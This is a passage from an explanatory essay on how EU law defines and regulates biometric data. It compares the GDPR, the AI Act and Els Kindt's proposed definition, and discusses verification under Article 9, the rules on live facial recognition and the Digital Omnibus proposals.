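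Jean Salomon, who had co-written the reply and had become the EAB's chief executive, said that the regulators had been receptive, according to Biometric Update's *Misunderstandings in biometrics targeted by EAB and EU regulator collaboration*. In his October speech, Wiewiórowski still presented the original paper as a way to correct public misconceptions and did not mention the EAB. However, he named the same three template-protection projects as the reply, which suggests that somebody in the Supervisor's office had read it. The peer-reviewed version, *A response to the European Data Protection Supervisor 'Misunderstandings in Biometrics'* (Busch, Czajka and colleagues, 2021), was more diplomatic. In 2020 the group had suggested that the regulators revise their paper, but now hoped to help with "any future revision."

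## What counts as biometric data: from the GDPR to the AI Act

In her 2013 book, Kindt asked legislators to restrict the collection and storage of biometric data. Three years later the EU adopted the GDPR, its first general data protection law to define such data. The definition leaves out most stored photographs, an omission Kindt has criticised in several publications. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, defines biometric data more broadly but still leaves out most stored photographs.

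### Three definitions

Kindt proposed her own definition in the book and repeated a version of it in her chapter on the EU's first attempt at regulating biometric data. The AI Now Institute (2023), an American research group, has the chapter online in a collection about regulating biometrics. The online copy is dated 2023, but Kindt almost certainly wrote the chapter in 2020, since it treats a European Commission paper from February 2020 as recent and cites nothing later.

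| | GDPR, Article 4(14) | Kindt's alternative | AI Act, Article 3(34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of data | Personal data | Personal data | Personal data |
| Characteristics | Physical, physiological or behavioural | Biological or behavioural, and unique or distinctive | Physical, physiological or behavioural |
| Processing | Data must result from "specific technical processing" | Data "used or fit for use by automated means" | Data must result from "specific technical processing" |
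| Function | Data must "allow or confirm the unique identification" of the person | Identification, or verification of an identity or another claim | None |
| Examples | Facial images, fingerprint data | None | Facial images, fingerprint data |

All three definitions cover the template in a fingerprint lock. Only Kindt's clearly covers a sharp portrait in a staff directory, because she would drop the technical processing requirement, which the AI Act kept, and software could use the portrait to recognise the person even if nobody has tried. Only the AI Act's is likely to cover a pulse reading that an employer's software uses to estimate stress. A pulse rate doesn't single anyone out, and the AI Act dropped the identification requirement, which Kindt would keep.

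The GDPR gives facial images as an example of biometric data, yet its wording seems to exclude most of them. Jasserand (2016), in *Legal Nature of Biometric Data*, read it more broadly than Kindt does. On that reading, an image of a fingerprint is biometric data, and a photograph can be too if it is good enough to recognise someone, but the fingertip itself is not. If a court agreed, the gap would be smaller than Kindt fears.

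### "Having yes, using no?"

The gap appeared during the negotiations. In 2012 the Commission proposed a definition without the words about technical processing, and the Council, which represents the member governments, added them in December 2014. The reason is given in Recital 51, part of the GDPR's non-binding preamble. Processing photographs should not "systematically" count as processing special categories of data, which are sensitive data that Article 9 forbids processing unless an exception applies. This concern is reasonable, because if every portrait were sensitive, a newspaper with a picture archive or a school with class photographs would need an exception to keep them.

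The title of Kindt's 2018 article, *Having yes, using no?*, sums up the objection that the law lets organisations have the images and restricts only what they do with them. Sumer and colleagues, including Kindt, cite the article for the point that an organisation can collect and store images under the GDPR's ordinary rules. One of these rules allows processing for the organisation's own "legitimate interests." According to Jasserand, European data protection authorities thought in 2003 that images were more likely than templates to reveal sensitive information. If they were right, the GDPR protects templates more strongly than images even though templates are less revealing.

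In the AI Now chapter, Kindt also argued that the definition conflicts with the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. The court has repeatedly held that storing people's unique characteristics in a database interferes with their private life, whether or not anyone uses the data. *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008) concerned fingerprints and DNA from people who had been suspected but not convicted of crimes. In *Gaughran v United Kingdom* (2020), the court took facial recognition into account and found that keeping a man's photograph, along with his fingerprints and DNA profile, interfered with his private life.

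These cases support Kindt's view of when protection should start. They are less useful for deciding how strict it should be, because an interference can be lawful if the state justifies it. They also concerned police records, so they may not apply to a company's file of customer portraits.

### A photograph database that the police search later

Suppose a football club keeps portraits of its 20,000 members so that it can print membership cards.

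1. When the club collects the portraits, it needs a legal basis, such as its contract with the members, and it has to keep the files secure. Article 9 doesn't apply, because no software has processed the faces to recognise anyone.
2. The police, who are investigating a robbery, obtain the portraits. They work under the Law Enforcement Directive, the GDPR's counterpart for police and criminal justice, which has the same definition. On Kindt's reading, they can collect the images without any limits specific to biometrics.
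3. Police software turns each portrait into a template and compares it with a picture of the robber. The data are now biometric. The search must be strictly necessary and come with safeguards. It normally needs a law that authorises it, unless it protects someone's vital interests or the members had clearly made the pictures public themselves.

The members have some protection throughout, but the strict rules apply only once the database exists and the police want to search it. The members may never hear about the search, because both laws allow countries to restrict the right to be informed.

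The second step is disputed. Sumer and colleagues note that the Law Enforcement Directive has no equivalent of Recital 51, and that police fingerprint systems often work with images instead of templates. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Directive may cover unprocessed images. That would protect the portraits once the police had them, but not while they were still with the club.

Under Kindt's definition the portraits would be biometric data from the first day. She also wanted the law to restrict storage in databases before it dealt with use, so the club might have to delete each file after printing the card. The drawback is that "fit for use" depends on the technology. Jasserand points out that whether a picture is good enough for facial recognition depends on the light, the exposure and the camera's resolution. As software gets better at recognising faces in poor pictures, old photographs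 would become biometric data even though nobody had changed them.

It is also unclear how Kindt's words about purpose limit the definition. If the organisation must intend to identify people, the definition again excludes the club's portraits. If it is enough that someone could use the images to identify people, which is probably what she meant, the definition also covers the newspaper archive and the class photographs, which Recital 51 was written to prevent. A rule aimed at large, searchable collections of portraits would address most of the danger without covering the school.

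EU legislators have used broader definitions elsewhere. The regulation on the Entry/Exit System, a border database, defines biometric data as fingerprint data and facial images. Two of the regulations on the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards use to share alerts, list photographs as biometric data. Each of these laws governs a particular database, so the question of whether class photographs are biometric data did not arise.

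### Does Article 9 cover verification?

Article 9 forbids processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone. A second dispute, over data that everyone agrees are biometric, is whether this includes verification, such as checking a gym's members at the door.

According to Sumer and colleagues, Kindt concluded in her 2018 article that Article 9 of the GDPR does not cover biometric verification. The definition in Article 4(14) mentions data that "allow or confirm" identification, which seems to refer to identification and verification respectively, but Article 9 has no equivalent of "confirm." In the AI Now chapter, Kindt called the point uncertain. She complained that this uncertainty discouraged companies from investing in verification and in methods that protect privacy, such as protected templates.

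Jasserand had reached the opposite conclusion in 2016. "Identifying" someone has a wider meaning in data protection law than it does for biometric engineers. Jasserand took "unique identification" to describe how certain the link to a person must be, rather than the type of comparison. On that view, a gym that confirms a member's identity also uniquely identifies that member. Jasserand conceded that Recital 51 leaves some doubt, because it mentions "unique identification or authentication" as if the two were different. The negotiating history doesn't help much, since the institutions added the words about purpose very late.

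Jasserand's reading fits the text better. If verification "confirms the unique identification" of a person, in the words of the definition, then unique identification can't mean only a database search. Kindt's reading makes better policy, because verification can work without a central database and is usually less dangerous. But it would also exempt a company that verifies people against templates on its own server, the arrangement Kindt has always warned about.

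The European Data Protection Board took the wider view in its guidelines on police facial recognition, finalised in April 2023, and the Spanish authority followed. A 2024 chapter co-written by Kindt and Jasserand reports this and sets out both readings without choosing between them, though it warns that leaving verification out of Article 9 might put people's rights at risk. The Board's guidelines influence national authorities, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 9 means.

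Legislators may make the question less important. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025) compares some of these changes with the current GDPR. One would add an exception to Article 9 for biometric verification, as long as the data needed for it stay under the person's control, according to Latham & Watkins' *Digital Omnibus EU Commission Proposes to Streamline GDPR and EU AI Act*. A template on the member's own phone would qualify, and one on the gym's server probably would not. The exception is close to what Kindt has recommended since her doctorate. It also suggests that the Commission accepts the wider reading, since verification would need no exception if Article 9 didn't cover it.

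The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises an opinion, probably from the EU's data protection bodies, that welcomed the exception for verification but wanted the recital to say that organisations should use less intrusive methods where reasonable. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a draft from the Cypriot presidency of the Council would have required such verification to be necessary and proportionate. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come. The exception would not address stored photographs.

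### Live facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. The AI Act's term for this is "real-time" remote biometric identification. It counts as identification on any reading of Article 9 of the GDPR, so anyone who uses it under the GDPR needs an exception.

Kindt thought the GDPR's exceptions were worded too generally to serve as the law that the human rights test requires for scanning a crowd with facial recognition. One exception allows processing for "reasons of substantial public interest" on the basis of a law, but it was unclear whether this authorised a public body or a company to scan a crowd. Her example was Brøndby Stadium in Denmark, where the data protection authority permitted automatic facial recognition at the entrances in May 2019. As with Discopas, the operator collects every visitor's biometric data to find a few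 troublemakers. Kindt cited the permit without discussing the authority's reasons.

She therefore suggested bans or moratoria on uses such as live facial recognition, unless they were strictly necessary and proportionate for substantial public interests described in law. A ban with such an exception works more like a strict licensing rule than an outright ban. She was firmer about political protest, writing that authorities should not decide case by case whether to use the technology if it affects the essence of the right to assemble peacefully.

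The police can make a good case for some uses. When a child disappears in a crowded station, officers may have one photograph and thousands of faces to check, and an hour's delay could matter. Software can check every face that passes a camera, and the operator can immediately delete the data of people who don't match. A total ban would rule this out, but Kindt's proposal would not if a law provided for it.

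The objection is that the system still scans everyone and makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. In her 2025 newsletter article, Kindt cites a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, with African people and women especially affected. A false match in the search for the child may lead to an awkward conversation, but one in the search for a terrorist may lead to an armed arrest.

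The AI Act comes down close to Kindt's position. Article 5 forbids the police to use live facial recognition in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions:

- a targeted search for victims or missing people
- a serious threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in certain serious crimes

A country that wants to use the exceptions must first pass its own law requiring a judge or an independent authority to authorise each use.

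But the ban applies only to law enforcement. A football club that scans supporters for its own purposes falls, in principle, under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and it still needs an exception under the GDPR. The legal position in Kindt's stadium example is therefore not much clearer than it was in 2020.

In March 2025 Hungary changed its laws to increase biometric surveillance at Pride events, and civil liberties groups argued that this violated the AI Act. Kindt mentions the dispute when she says that the Act's distinction between "real-time" and "post" identification may still cause discussion. The ban covers only real-time identification, but people still have good reason to stay away from a march if police can film it and search the footage the next day.

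### The study for the Commission and the 2025 article

In a study for the Commission dated 24 January 2025, Kindt covered the Article 5 prohibitions on social scoring, predictive policing, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, as well as the procedures for authorising live facial recognition. Jasserand wrote a companion study on the bans on live facial recognition and on scraping facial images. The Commission issued its guidelines on prohibited practices on 4 February, eleven days after the date on Kindt's study. If the studies influenced the guidelines, the officials had probably seen earlier drafts. When Kindt's newsletter article came out that June, her study was still awaiting publication, and she didn't say in the article how much of it the Commission had used.

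The article explains the Act to biometrics engineers and describes four bans that involve biometric data. Besides live facial recognition by the police, they are:

- **Emotion recognition at work and in education**, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre may not analyse its agents' voices for signs of anger. If it analyses its customers' voices, the system is high-risk but legal.
- **Biometric categorisation** that infers someone's race, sexuality, union membership, or political, religious or philosophical views. The ban doesn't cover the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets or categorisation in law enforcement. It also spares minor features that a commercial product needs for technical reasons, such as a filter that shows shoppers how a product would look on them.
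- **Untargeted scraping** of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build or expand facial recognition databases. Clearview AI, an American company, had licensed such technology to European police forces, and several data protection authorities fined it.

The scraping ban comes closest to Kindt's old demand for protection from the moment of collection, because it applies before anyone searches for a face. It would not help the members of the football club, who gave their portraits directly to the club.

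Kindt cites the scraping ban as Article 5(1)(d), but it is in Article 5(1)(e). Point (d) covers predictive policing, as her own endnotes indicate. She correctly states that the prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. She gives August 2027 for the high-risk rules, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed in July 2026, amended the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for biometric systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

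The AI Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. An engineer can therefore build an emotion detector in the laboratory without breaking the Act, but may not test it on staff in a real office. Kindt advises developers who plan to sell a system to prepare early for the Act's documentation duties. She usually wants exceptions kept narrow, but she thinks the GDPR's exception for research with sensitive data should extend to research that leads to commercial AI systems.

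The AI Act does follow Kindt's approach to verification. It does not classify systems used only for verification as high-risk, and the GDPR remains the main law for them.

### Does the AI Act harmonise the definitions?

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act copied the GDPR's definition of biometric data. In November 2022 the Council proposed removing the identification requirement. The Parliament wanted to keep the GDPR's definition and add a second category, "biometrics-based data," for signals such as facial expressions, pulse and typing patterns, whether or not they identify anyone. The final text uses the Council's definition.

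Sumer and colleagues find the result logical, because software can infer emotions or ethnicity from a face without knowing whose face it is. But they doubt that it harmonises the law. When a shop's cameras measure customers' expressions, the measurements are biometric data under the AI Act but may not be under the GDPR. Recital 14 of the Act adds to the confusion, because under it the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's definition, even though the Act's own definition is different. Sumer and colleagues call for a separate law with a single approach to defining biometric data.

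Part of their chapter relies on an unofficial draft, and in one place the chapter says that emotion recognition and biometric categorisation had been dropped from the agreed text. Both are in the final Act. The mistake doesn't affect the argument about definitions.

Sumer and colleagues' case for a single definition is weaker than their complaint about Recital 14. A law on emotion recognition needs a term that covers expressions and pulse rates, while a law on databases needs one that covers stored faces. They accept that special purposes can justify different definitions in laws on borders or payments, and the same could be true of AI. In the 2025 article, Kindt seems more comfortable with having different definitions. She explains that the AI Act's definition was written for particular AI systems, and that the GDPR's also applies whenever someone processes personal data. Neither definition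 gives special protection to an unprocessed photograph.
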